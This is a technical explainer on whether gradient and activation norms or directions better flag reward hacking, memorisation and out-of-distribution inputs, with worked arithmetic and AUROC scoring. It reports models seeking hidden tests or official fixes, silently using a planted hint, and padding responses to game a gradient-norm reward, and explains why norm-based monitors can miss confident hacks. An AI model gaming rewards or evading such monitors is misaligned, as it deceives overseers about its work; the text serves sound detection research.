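# Norm versus direction as signals of undesired behavior in gradients and activations

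## What are norm and direction, and how is a warning signal scored?

A vector is an ordered list of numbers with a norm, which is its length, and a direction, which is the way it points. The numbers a neural network computes internally for an input, called activations, form one vector, and the derivatives that training uses to adjust the network, called gradients, form another. Researchers use both as warning signals because an unusual vector may indicate that a model is cheating on its task, has memorised a piece of its training data, or faces an input unlike anything it trained on. Some detection methods use only the norm and others only the direction, and the choice matters because one can contain a signal that the other lacks.

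### Activations, loss and gradients in a small network

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit adds the two inputs, and the other doubles the second input. For the input (1, 2), the hidden units compute (3, 4), which is the network's activation at the hidden layer. The activation is often called a hidden state in work on language models and a feature vector in work on image classifiers. In a large language model, the activation at one layer has thousands of entries instead of two.

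The output unit multiplies the two activation entries by its weights, 0.2 and 0.1, and adds the results to get 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Training compares this output with a target, using a loss to measure how wrong it is. If the target is 0 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5. The per-example gradient lists, for each weight in the network, how fast the loss on this example would change if that weight increased slightly. For the two output weights, each entry is the error times the matching activation, which gives (3, 4). Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient, so here it lowers both output weights.

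If the target is 2 instead, the output is as far off as before, so the loss is again 0.5. But the gradient for the output weights is now (−3, −4), and training raises both weights. The gradient entries for the four hidden-layer weights also change sign.

### Splitting a vector

The norm of (3, 4) is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. This is the L2 norm, which is what "norm" usually means. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values and gives 7. Dividing the vector by its L2 norm gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one. The opposite gradient, (−3, −4), also has norm 5, but its direction is (−0.6, −0.8). A detector that uses only the norm or only the loss cannot tell these two examples apart, although they push the weights in opposite ways. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same direction and differ only in norm.

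Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) after each is scaled to length one. It equals 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), 0 for the perpendicular pair (3, 4) and (4, −3), and −1 for (3, 4) and (−3, −4).

Loss scale is the numerical size of the loss, which depends on how the loss is calculated as well as on how well the model does. A language model's loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, add this up over a whole response. A token with probability 0.9 contributes about 0.105, so a response of ten such tokens has a loss of about 1.05 and one of a hundred has a loss of about 10.5, even though the model was equally sure of every token. Averaging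 would give about 0.105 for both. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant multiplies the norm of its gradient by the same constant and leaves the direction unchanged.

### What each signal needs

Norm and loss appeal to people who build detectors because each is a single number computed from one example, without first collecting labelled cases of cheating. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, made this argument for GradNorm, a detector that uses the norm of an image classifier's gradient. GradNorm needs no examples of strange images, and it needs no correct label for the image because its loss compares the classifier's output with an even spread over all classes. They contrasted it with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the typical activations of each class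 and therefore requires activations from the entire training set. A norm-based detector still needs a sample of normal cases to set the threshold for raising an alarm.

A direction can serve as a warning only when there is another direction to compare it with. That reference direction can come from labelled data. For example, a linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a label. Training finds one weight for each entry of the activation, and the weighted sum is the score. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses a related method, scoring a proposed exam answer by how far the model's activation extends along a direction calibrated on labelled answers.

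Cluster centres can be used instead. Wang and colleagues scale each gradient to length one and group the gradients into two clusters. They then use a strong language model, in place of a human expert, to identify which cluster holds the cheating from the 16 examples nearest each centre. A third option is to use a subspace, such as the plane through a few known gradients. The score is then the share of a new vector that lies inside the subspace.

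A probe's score usually depends on an activation's norm as well as its direction, though probes are often loosely described as directional. For example, a probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) gives a score of 5 to the activation (3, 4) and 10 to (6, 8), which points in the same direction but is twice as long. The score reflects direction alone only if the activations are first scaled to equal length.

### Four things a detector may look for

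Reward hacking is getting high reward through a flaw in the reward rather than by doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term for exploits aimed at a reward or a measurement mechanism, while "specification gaming" is the broader name for meeting an objective as literally stated but missing its purpose. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard repair tasks in an environment built so that the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer. The models searched the repository's history for the official fix, and some also searched the file system for a newer copy of the source code or for the hidden tests.

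Such attempts are visible in a log of the model's actions. Wang and colleagues studied a less visible kind by planting the correct answer to a mathematics problem in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In one case, the model wrote a plausible derivation that ended at the planted answer, 6, without mentioning the hint. When they removed the hint, it answered 5. The text alone gives a monitor little evidence that the model used the hint, which is a major reason to examine gradients and activations.

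Memorisation is a model's retention of specific training examples, beyond what it learned about the general pattern. The clearest case is a model that continues a training document word for word, and a prominent definition cited in *Learned or Memorized?* (2025) requires this verbatim output. Other cases are harder to distinguish from ordinary learning. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives the example of the training question "What is 2^100?". A model that answers correctly may have stored the answer or worked it out, and only storing it is unintended memorisation.

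An anomaly is a case that departs from normal operation. One fault in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), for example, is random noise added to the state readings of a simulated lunar lander, which makes the readings unreliable but leaves the task and the craft unchanged. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, while an in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same one. A photograph of a house number is OOD for a model trained only on pictures of animals and vehicles. The two categories, anomalous and OOD, overlap but are not the same, since a rare input from the training distribution can also look anomalous.

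### Scoring a detector by hand

Suppose a detector scores every response, and its builders decide beforehand that a higher score means more suspicion. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive case, here a hack, scores above a random negative case, here an honest response. Under the definition in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020), a tie counts as one half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

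Suppose three hacks have gradient norms of 9, 7 and 4, and three honest responses have norms of 6, 3 and 2. The hacks at 9 and 7 have higher norms than all three honest responses, and the hack at 4 has a higher norm than two of them. The hack therefore has the higher norm in eight of the nine possible pairs of one hack and one honest response, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. The table compares this invented detector, A, with two others.

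| Detector | Hacks | Honest responses | Pairs won, of 9 | AUROC | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 4 | 6, 3, 2 | 8 | 0.89 | informative |
| B | 9, 5, 1 | 7, 5, 3 | 4.5 | 0.50 | uninformative |
| C | 6, 3, 2 | 9, 7, 4 | 1 | 0.11 | anti-predictive |

Detector B is uninformative because a higher score makes a hack neither more nor less likely. Still, the hacks tend to lie further from 5 on both sides, so the distance from 5, used as a new score, would have an AUROC of 0.72. Detector C is anti-predictive, meaning that its AUROC is below 0.5 when the sign of the score was fixed in advance. A reviewer who started with its highest scores would read honest responses first.

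The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common positive cases are, but AUROC does not, because it compares rankings. If 10 of 1,000 responses are hacks, a threshold that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest responses produces about 50 false alarms. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, point out that AUROC does not show which threshold to use, and that two detectors with the same AUROC can perform differently at the threshold that matters.

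For this reason, work on OOD inputs often also reports FPR95, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. If a threshold accepts 95 of 100 ID images and 40 of 100 OOD images, the FPR95 is 40%. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. The name can be confusing because it follows the convention in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), where ID images are the positives and a false positive is an accepted OOD image. Switching to that convention doesn't change the AUROC if the sign of the score is flipped along with the labels.

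### Why reversing the score is not a repair

Reversing detector C's scores would turn its AUROC of 0.11 into 0.89, but choosing the sign after seeing the labels biases the result upward. If a score is pure noise, three hacks and three honest responses can be ranked in 20 equally likely patterns. Two of these give an AUROC of 0.89 or more, and another two give 0.11 or less. Anyone who can pick the sign afterwards will therefore report at least 0.89 one time in five, and the average AUROC of pure noise rises from 0.50 to 0.71. According to the *Frequently asked questions* for pROC, a package for the R statistics language, pROC chooses the sign automatically by default, and users who shuffle or resample their data should then expect an average AUROC above 0.5. It recommends setting the sign explicitly.

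More data removes most of this luck, but a real reversal may still not hold on other data. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained generative models on image collections and scored new images by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model assigns to an image. Apart from its sign, this is the same kind of quantity as a language model's loss. The researchers set the expected direction in advance: images from other collections would have lower likelihood. A model trained on house numbers matched this expectation, with an AUROC of 0.980 against CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. A model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.496 against celebrity faces and 0.105 against house numbers. The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.100 to 0.110, so sampling chance does not explain the reversal.

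Flipping the sign would raise 0.105 to 0.895 but lower 0.980 to 0.020. Flipping it for only one model does not help either. When Bomatter and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 model damaged versions of its own test images, likelihood had an AUROC of 1.00 for added Gaussian noise and 0.20 for Gaussian blur. Flipping the sign to suit blur would therefore rank the noisy images as more normal than the undamaged ones.

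*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reversal arises only when the foreign images are simpler than the training images, meaning that they vary in fewer independent ways. If this is right, the correct sign depends on a property of the foreign images that the person deploying a detector does not know beforehand.

A flipped detector is therefore trustworthy only after its builders have fixed the new sign and tested it on fresh cases of the kind it will be used on. It also helps to have a reason to expect that sign before seeing the data. Huang and colleagues expected larger gradient norms for familiar images because their loss measures how far a classifier's output is from an even spread over classes, and the output on familiar images is usually far from even. When they used the classifier's own top class as the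 target instead, familiar images had smaller norms, as one would expect because training reduces that loss.

The typicality score, which Bomatter and colleagues tested as a baseline, avoids choosing a sign by flagging images whose likelihood is far above or below the training average. It raised the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 model against house numbers from 0.105 to 0.790. Against celebrity faces it reached only 0.421, because the likelihoods of the faces overlap with those of the CIFAR-10 images and can cluster more tightly around the average.

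## What determines how large a gradient or an activation is?

The norm of a gradient or activation helps detect undesired behaviour only if the factors that make it large correlate with that behaviour. A gradient is larger when the model gave the chosen token a low probability, the activation behind the prediction was large, the gradient averages over few tokens or, in reinforcement learning, the reward was unusual for that prompt. An activation's norm depends on the layer, the token's position and how the network normalises its vectors. A model can cheat or recite memorised text without changing any of these factors in the way a detector's builder expects.

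### The gradient of the output layer

The last layer of a language model turns an activation h into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit of token k is the dot product of h with that token's row of weights, z_k = W_k · h. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If the text continues with token c, the cross-entropy loss is −log p_c, which equals −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

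The derivative of the logarithm of the sum with respect to z_k is exactly p_k, while −z_c adds −1 for the chosen token and nothing for the others. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is therefore p − y, where y has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. This vector is the prediction error. A small increase in the weight W_kj changes z_k by h_j times as much, so the chain rule gives (p_k − y_k) h_j as the gradient entry for that weight. All the entries together form a matrix with one row per token and one column per entry of h:

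gradient = (p − y) hᵀ

Its squared norm is the sum of (p_k − y_k)² h_j² over all k and j. That sum factors into the sum of the squared errors times the sum of the squared activation entries, so

‖gradient‖ = ‖p − y‖ × ‖h‖

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and h has norm 10. If the chosen token has probability 0.5, the error is (−0.5, 0.5), with norm 0.71, and the gradient norm is about 7.1. If it has probability 0.95, the error is (−0.05, 0.05) and the gradient norm is about 0.71. A hack whose tokens the model gives high probability can therefore have a smaller gradient than an honest answer whose tokens it gives lower probability. A memorised string also has a small gradient, because the model gives nearly all the probability to each next token.

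The two errors in this example point in the same direction, and confidence changed only their norm. The direction depends on the token the model produced and the activation that led to it.

With a vocabulary of N tokens, the chosen token's entry in the error is −(1 − p_c) and the other entries add up to 1 − p_c. The norm is smallest when the other entries are all equal, which gives √(N/(N−1)) × (1 − p_c), barely more than 1 − p_c when N is large. It is largest when only one of the other entries is nonzero, as in the two-token example, which gives √2 × (1 − p_c). The chosen token's probability therefore determines the error's norm to within a factor of about 1.4.

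Loss and gradient norm both fall as the model becomes confident, but loss keeps growing as a token becomes more surprising, while the error's norm can't exceed √2, about 1.41. For example, a token with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and one with probability 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2.

*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) extends this range to the rest of the network. It proves that the gradient norm with respect to the activation at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − p_c. The multiples depend on how much each later layer can shrink or stretch a vector, so the bounds can be very loose. If each of 30 layers could shrink or stretch a gradient by 10%, that alone would make the upper bound about 400 times the lower one. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a confident token having a larger gradient than an unconfident one in the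 lower layers. But in the paper's measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the gradient norm over all parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − p_c.

The formula also covers other targets. *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) points out that GradNorm's score is a product of the same form, the L1 norm of the activation times the output's distance from a uniform distribution over classes.

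### Averaging over a long response

A response has many tokens, and its gradient is usually the average of their gradients. Suppose that each of T token gradients has norm g, and that c is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two different tokens. Squaring the average and collecting terms gives

‖average gradient‖ = g × √(1/T + (1 − 1/T) c)

If all the token gradients point the same way, c is 1 and response length doesn't affect the norm. If they are perpendicular on average, c is 0 and the norm is g/√T, so a response four times as long has half the norm. Even slight agreement in direction matters in long responses. When c is 0.01, going from 100 to 1,000 tokens lowers the norm from 0.14g to 0.10g, compared with a fall from 0.10g to 0.03g when c is 0. If the loss sums the token losses instead of averaging them, every norm is T times larger, and longer responses have larger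 gradients.

A difference in length can cancel the effect of a difference in confidence on the gradient norm. Suppose a hack has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.95, and an honest answer has 400 tokens, each with probability 0.90. Assume again that there are two possible tokens, h has norm 10 and the token gradients are perpendicular. Each token gradient has norm 0.71 in the hack and 1.41 in the honest answer. Averaging over tokens divides these norms by √100 and √400 respectively, so both responses have a gradient norm of 0.071.

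*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by grouping a model's responses by length.

| Average tokens | Gradient norm | Norm × √tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 180 | 2,850 |
| 500 | 130 | 2,910 |
| 750 | 105 | 2,880 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 2,840 |

The corrected figure is nearly constant, as it would be if token gradients were almost perpendicular on average. Differences in difficulty could have contributed, since the bins contain different responses, but they would have to follow the square root of length closely to produce this pattern alone.

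Wen and colleagues used the norm as a reward, training models to prefer responses with small gradients without checking whether the answers were right. When they left out the √T correction, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to write longer and longer responses. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, was 0.08%, compared with 81.8% with the correction. This reward hacking is expected from the formula, since padding lowers the gradient norm without improving the answer. Leaving out the correction had a much smaller effect on a 7-billion-parameter model, whose average mathematics accuracy was 68.3% without it and 69.8% with it.

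The corrected norm did help predict which responses were correct. The researchers ranked eight responses to each mathematics problem by corrected norm. Early in training, the responses with the smallest norm were correct 70.5% of the time, and those with the largest were correct 52.7% of the time. Ten steps later, the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%. The norm mostly reflects confidence, so this is probably because confident answers to these problems were more often correct. This would not help a detector that expects hacks to have large gradients, because a confident hack would also have a small norm.

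The comparison was also limited to responses to the same prompt. The norm's scale varied substantially across prompts, with extreme outliers, so the reward used only each response's rank among the eight. Without the ranking, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.2% instead of 43.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

### Gradients in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds another factor. A policy-gradient method raises the probability of responses that earned more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The advantage A measures how much better or worse a response did. It multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability, so the norm for one token at the output layer becomes

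|A| × ‖p − y‖ × ‖h‖

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason, the model writes several responses to one prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a hack earns a reward of 1, an honest failure earns 0, and the group has eight responses. A hack's advantage is then 2.65 if it is the only hack in the group, 1 if there are four, and 0.38 if there are seven. If all eight are hacks, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The gradient is then zero too, unless training includes a separate penalty for drifting from the original model, as some versions of GRPO do.

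The norm therefore shrinks as a hack spreads, even if the probability of each token stays the same. In practice, the hack's tokens also become more probable with training, which shrinks the norm further. A large norm does not prove a hack either, since an honest solution that appears in only one of eight responses also has an advantage of 2.65.

A negative advantage reverses the direction of a response's gradient without changing its norm. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compared the gradients from responses with positive and negative advantages in a model trained on mathematics. The positive gradients had the larger norm, at 122% of the full gradient's norm compared with 92% for the negative ones. But the negative gradients were closer to the full gradient in direction, at an average angle of 28° compared with 41° for the positive ones, so judging influence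 by norm alone would have misidentified which group had more effect on the update's direction.

These are mean principal angles, which measure how far the 128 strongest directions in one gradient matrix are, as a set, from the 128 strongest in another. For comparison, two random sets of 128 directions in a 3,500-dimensional space would be about 80° apart.

Several groups have found that tokens with low probability dominate policy gradients, as the error formula predicts:

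- *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* found that the gradient from tokens with probability below 0.2 had a norm of 409% of the full gradient's, against 50% for tokens above 0.8. These are not shares of a total, because the gradients of different tokens can cancel and an average over fewer tokens shrinks less.
- *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined a training step of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The model rarely sampled low-probability tokens, yet they accounted for most of the total gradient size.
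- *GMTS* (2026) found that, on logarithmic axes, the size of a token's log-probability gradient rises roughly in a straight line with entropy, the uncertainty of the whole next-token distribution.

Entropy is an imperfect stand-in for the chosen token's probability. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02, its entropy is low, but the error's norm is about 1.39 when it picks the second token.

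To test how this dominance affects a model, Yang and colleagues updated it using only the tokens with probability below 0.25. The probabilities of the high-probability tokens changed more than when they updated on those tokens directly. After a normal update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75 became more probable, although a positive advantage is meant to raise a token's probability. A token with a small gradient can therefore still change a good deal in probability, because the large gradients of other tokens affect it.

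High-probability tokens can instead dominate the gradient, depending on how the training algorithm reuses its data. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses, and it drops a token from the gradient once its probability has moved too far in the desired direction. The limit for this clipping is typically a 20% change from the original probability. If an update raises a token's logit by 0.3, a token at 0.01 becomes 34% more probable and crosses the limit, while one at 0.95 becomes only 1.3% more probable. With many updates per batch, clipping therefore removes mainly low-probability tokens, and *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* found that high-probability tokens then dominate. It also compared a clipped gradient with one computed in a single step on fresh responses. Their norms were nearly identical, at 100% and 98%, but their directions were 47°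 apart.

### What makes two gradients point the same way

When several responses to a problem are all correct, GRPO gives them the same advantage, so it cannot favour those with better reasoning. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) introduced Gradient-Aligned Reward in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* to separate these responses by direction. It gives a correct response a bonus if its gradient signal points in nearly the same direction as that of an expert's written solution.

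The output-layer formula explains what such a comparison measures. For two tokens with errors e₁ and e₂ and activations h₁ and h₂, the dot product of the gradients is (e₁ · e₂)(h₁ · h₂). Dividing by the norms gives

cos(gradients) = cos(e₁, e₂) × cos(h₁, h₂)

If the errors have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.45. Two gradients align closely only when the model made a similar error from a similar internal state. Identical activations followed by different tokens can still produce nearly perpendicular gradients.

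For whole responses, the dot product is an average of such products over every pair of tokens, one from each response. Zheng and colleagues proved that this average approximately equals the dot product of the average errors times the dot product of the average activations. The approximation is good when the errors vary little within a response, and it can fail when they are correlated with the activations. For example, if a response has two tokens with errors e and −e and activations h and −h, both averages are zero, so the approximation gives a gradient of zero. The true average gradient is ehᵀ, because the minus signs cancel.

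The reward uses a vector with fewer entries than the full gradient matrix. For each token, it multiplies the activation, entry by entry, by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then averages the results over the response and scales the average to length one. The proof connecting this vector to the full gradient gives a tight bound only if the output weights stretch different directions about equally.

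The clearest test covered six problems that have more than one standard solution. Correct responses that used the expert's method had an average cosine similarity of 0.45 with the expert solution, compared with 0.13 for correct responses that used another method. On a problem about an equilateral triangle, responses that rotated complex numbers, the expert's method, averaged 0.52, and those that worked with distances averaged 0.11. Norm cannot explain the gap because all the vectors have length one. But six problems is a small sample, and the responses came from training that had already rewarded this similarity.

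The method brought modest gains as a training signal. On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with it solved 9.17% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 8.00% for ordinary GRPO. Rewarding alignment alone, without checking answers, performed well below ordinary GRPO, so similarity to an expert's gradient could refine the correctness check but not replace it.

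### Why later layers barely see an activation's norm

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. In the usual "pre-norm" arrangement, each attention or feed-forward sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the original. A common normalisation is RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = w ⊙ x / √(mean of the squared entries of x + ε)

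Here w is a list of learned weights, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, multiplying x by a positive number a multiplies both the numerator and the square root by a, so the output stays the same. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its root mean square of 3.54 gives (0.85, 1.13), and dividing (6, 8) by its root mean square of 7.07 gives the same result. Before the learned weights apply, every vector with d entries therefore has norm √d, and two such vectors can differ only in direction. The weights then scale some entries more than others, so the final norm can vary, but only with the direction of x.

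The gradient through RMSNorm depends on the norm of the input. RMSNorm is a function f whose output doesn't change when the input is rescaled, so f(ax) = f(x) for any positive a. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives a f′(ax) = f′(x), so f′(ax) = f′(x)/a. If the input is ten times as long, the gradient that passes back through the normalisation is a tenth as large, provided that the input's direction and everything after the normalisation stay the same. This is because a change of fixed size rotates a long vector less than a short one. In a middle layer, some of the gradient also bypasses the normalisation through the residual stream, and this inverse scaling does not apply directly to that part.

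Many language models also normalise the residual stream just before the output layer. The h in the output-layer formula is then the normalised vector, whose norm changes little, so the gradient norm at that layer depends mostly on the prediction error. In an image classifier without this step, ‖h‖ can vary freely and affect the gradient norm more.

The norm still affects what later layers do, because each new output is added to the stream before the next normalisation. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the same update can turn a residual stream substantially when the stream's norm is small but barely move it when the norm is large. If a sublayer adds a perpendicular vector of norm 10, a stream of norm 10 turns by 45°, one of norm 100 by 5.7° and one of norm 1,000 by 0.6°. A network could use this to measure the norm, because a fixed vector added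 by one sublayer makes up more of the next sublayer's normalised input when the stream's norm is small.

The norm of the residual stream also tends to grow with depth. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the stream as a direct sum of all the earlier sublayer outputs. The norm of a sum of n outputs with equal norms grows as √n if they are perpendicular to each other and as n if they point the same way. Outputs can also cancel, so growth is not guaranteed. The Beam developers normalise each sublayer's output as well as its input and divide the stream by the square root of the number of sublayers. The same input can therefore produce activations with very different norms in two models solely because their designs differ.

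*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays small until the last few layers. This makes it hard to compare a change in norm at one layer with a change of the same size at another.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

In many language models, a few tokens have activations far larger than the others. These massive activations are concentrated in a few entries of the vector and usually occur on the first token or on tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. The same tokens tend to be attention sinks, which receive a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens.

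Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the large values to one layer. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation looks ordinary until that layer's feed-forward part makes it hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. The residual stream then carries it through the following layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrowed the trigger further, to one entry in the input of one feed-forward layer. The massive activation appears once that entry passes a certain value.

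Qwen3-4B adds no special start marker, so its first token is whatever the text begins with. Even so, Shi and colleagues found that after this layer the first token's activation had nearly the same norm and direction for inputs from different tasks. The activation's norm reflects the token's position much more than the content of the text. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the example "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." produced massive activations mainly on "Summer" and the first full stop. The models studied mix two kinds of attention, and the layers where the large values appeared depended on the mixture.

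RMSNorm brings the vector down to an ordinary norm but does not restore the lost content, because the few huge entries dominate the calculation and the other entries shrink almost to zero. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) showed that different tokens with massive activations become nearly the same sparse vector. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarities between them approach 1.0 after the layers that create the large values. Attention heads can learn to respond to this nearly constant vector, which helps explain why these tokens receive so much attention.

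A detector that averages over all tokens can therefore measure mostly the sink. Suppose the first token has norm 10,000 and the other 99 tokens have norm 100. The average norm is 199, and half of it comes from the first token. For a text of only 20 tokens with the same norms, the average is 595. Directional methods have the same problem. If a detector averages the activation vectors themselves, the first token contributes a vector of norm 100, while the other 99, if roughly perpendicular to each other, together contribute one of norm about 10. Two unrelated 100-token texts would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Leaving out the sink tokens, or scaling each token's activation to length one before averaging, removes most of the distortion.

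### Equal norms, different directions

Even without sinks, vectors with many entries tend to have similar norms. Let x have d independent entries, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each squared entry has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared norm has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For large d, the norm is therefore about √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 whatever d is. With 4,096 entries, the norm is about 64, and its standard deviation is about 1% of that. The directions spread over the whole space, and two such vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity that has mean 0 and standard deviation of about 0.016.

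The table shows how well a detector could separate two populations of such vectors. "Projection" is a linear probe's score along the direction of the shift, or along any fixed direction when there is no shift.

| Difference between the populations | AUROC of norm | AUROC of projection |
|---|---|---|
| One has mean 0 and the other a mean of length 3 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Their means have length 3 and point opposite ways | 0.50 | above 0.99 |
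| Same mean, but one has entries 5% more spread out | above 0.99 | 0.50 |

A shift of length 3 is large along its own direction, where the standard deviation is 1, but it raises the typical norm only from 64 to 64.07. If two populations have opposite means, they are mirror images, so their norms have exactly the same distribution however far apart the means are. With means of length 64, typical norms in both populations are about 90.5, but the cosine similarity is about 0.5 between two vectors from the same population and about −0.5 between two from different populations.

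The same concentration makes the norm sensitive to a change in overall scale. Increasing every entry's standard deviation by 5% raises the typical norm from 64 to 67.2, which is more than four times the norm's own standard deviation. The average projection along any direction stays at zero, so no linear probe can detect the change, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

The entries of real activations are correlated, and some vary far more than others, so norms vary more than they would if the entries were independent with equal variance. If all the variation lay in 50 independent directions of equal variance, norms would vary by about 10% instead of 1%. The measured variation in norm differs between language models.

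## Do gradient norms identify out-of-distribution inputs?

Gradient norms can separate familiar images from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones, but the loss determines whether the OOD images have the larger or smaller norm. The norm usually works best at a classifier's output layer, but there it contains no information beyond the activation and the predicted probabilities, which the network computes anyway. Newer detectors use the gradient's direction, and one is among the most consistent detectors of any kind on image benchmarks.

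### Two opposite expectations

Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, expected unfamiliar images to have larger gradients. In training, a larger gradient means a larger change to the weights, and a trained network should need little change to handle an image like those it has already learned. Computing a gradient requires a label, but the correct label is unknown when the network is in use. Lee and AlRegib therefore used a "confounding label" that marks every class as present. For a familiar image, they reasoned, the network only has to link its existing features to this label. For an unfamiliar image, it also has to learn new features, so the gradient should be larger.

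A year later, Huang and colleagues expected the opposite from GradNorm, whose target gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. Its loss differs slightly from Lee and AlRegib's, though Igoe and colleagues treat the two as the same. Lee and AlRegib use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and set the target to yes for every class. For a class with logit z and softmax probability p, the derivative of GradNorm's loss with respect to z is p − 1/C. The derivative of the binary loss is proportional to σ(z) − 1, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Adding 5 to every logit leaves each p unchanged but moves every σ(z) towards 1, so it shrinks only the binary loss's derivatives.

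Lee and AlRegib first tested their expectation on a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The squared gradient norms were smaller for new digits than for colour photographs and house numbers, though the difference was clearer in some layers than in others. The losses for the new digits overlapped with those for the other images.

Their detector records the squared gradient norm for each set of weights and passes the list to a small second network, which they trained on gradients from both familiar and unfamiliar images. The second network can therefore learn, for each layer, whether a larger norm suggests a familiar or an unfamiliar image. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection, the AUROC was 0.998 against images of house numbers and 0.932 against Tiny ImageNet, a set of varied small photographs. In each case the detector had trained on images from the same unfamiliar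 collection, so these figures do not show how well it would detect a new kind of image. When Huang and colleagues trained it on random noise instead, its FPR95 was 15.45 percentage points worse than GradNorm's.

Later work kept the original expectation. In *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Lee, Prabhushankar and Alregib again interpret gradients as the amount of change a model needs to represent an input. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Network* (2024) uses the expected gradient norm to measure uncertainty, on the grounds that gradients are close to zero for familiar samples.

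Both expectations can be right, depending on the loss, since GradNorm's ordering reversed when the target was the network's top class. This does not fully explain the MNIST result, because the all-classes label is neither the top class nor an even spread across classes. The photographs may have produced larger activations than digits on a plain background.

### How GradNorm scores an image

GradNorm has four steps:

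1. The classifier processes the image, which gives an activation h just before the output layer and a probability for each of the C classes.
2. The loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and a target of 1/C for every class. This equals the ordinary loss averaged over all C possible labels.
3. Backpropagation gives the derivative of this loss with respect to each output-layer weight.
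4. The score is the L1 norm of these derivatives. A low score means that the image is probably OOD.

Like any output-layer gradient norm, the score is a product of two factors:

score = ‖h‖₁ × Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|

Suppose there are four classes and ‖h‖₁ is 10. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the distance from an even spread is 1.44 and the score is 14.4. If they are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the distance is 0.30 and the score is 3.0. If the network is wrongly just as confident about an out-of-distribution image as in the first case, the distance is again 1.44, so the score can be lower only if ‖h‖₁ is smaller.

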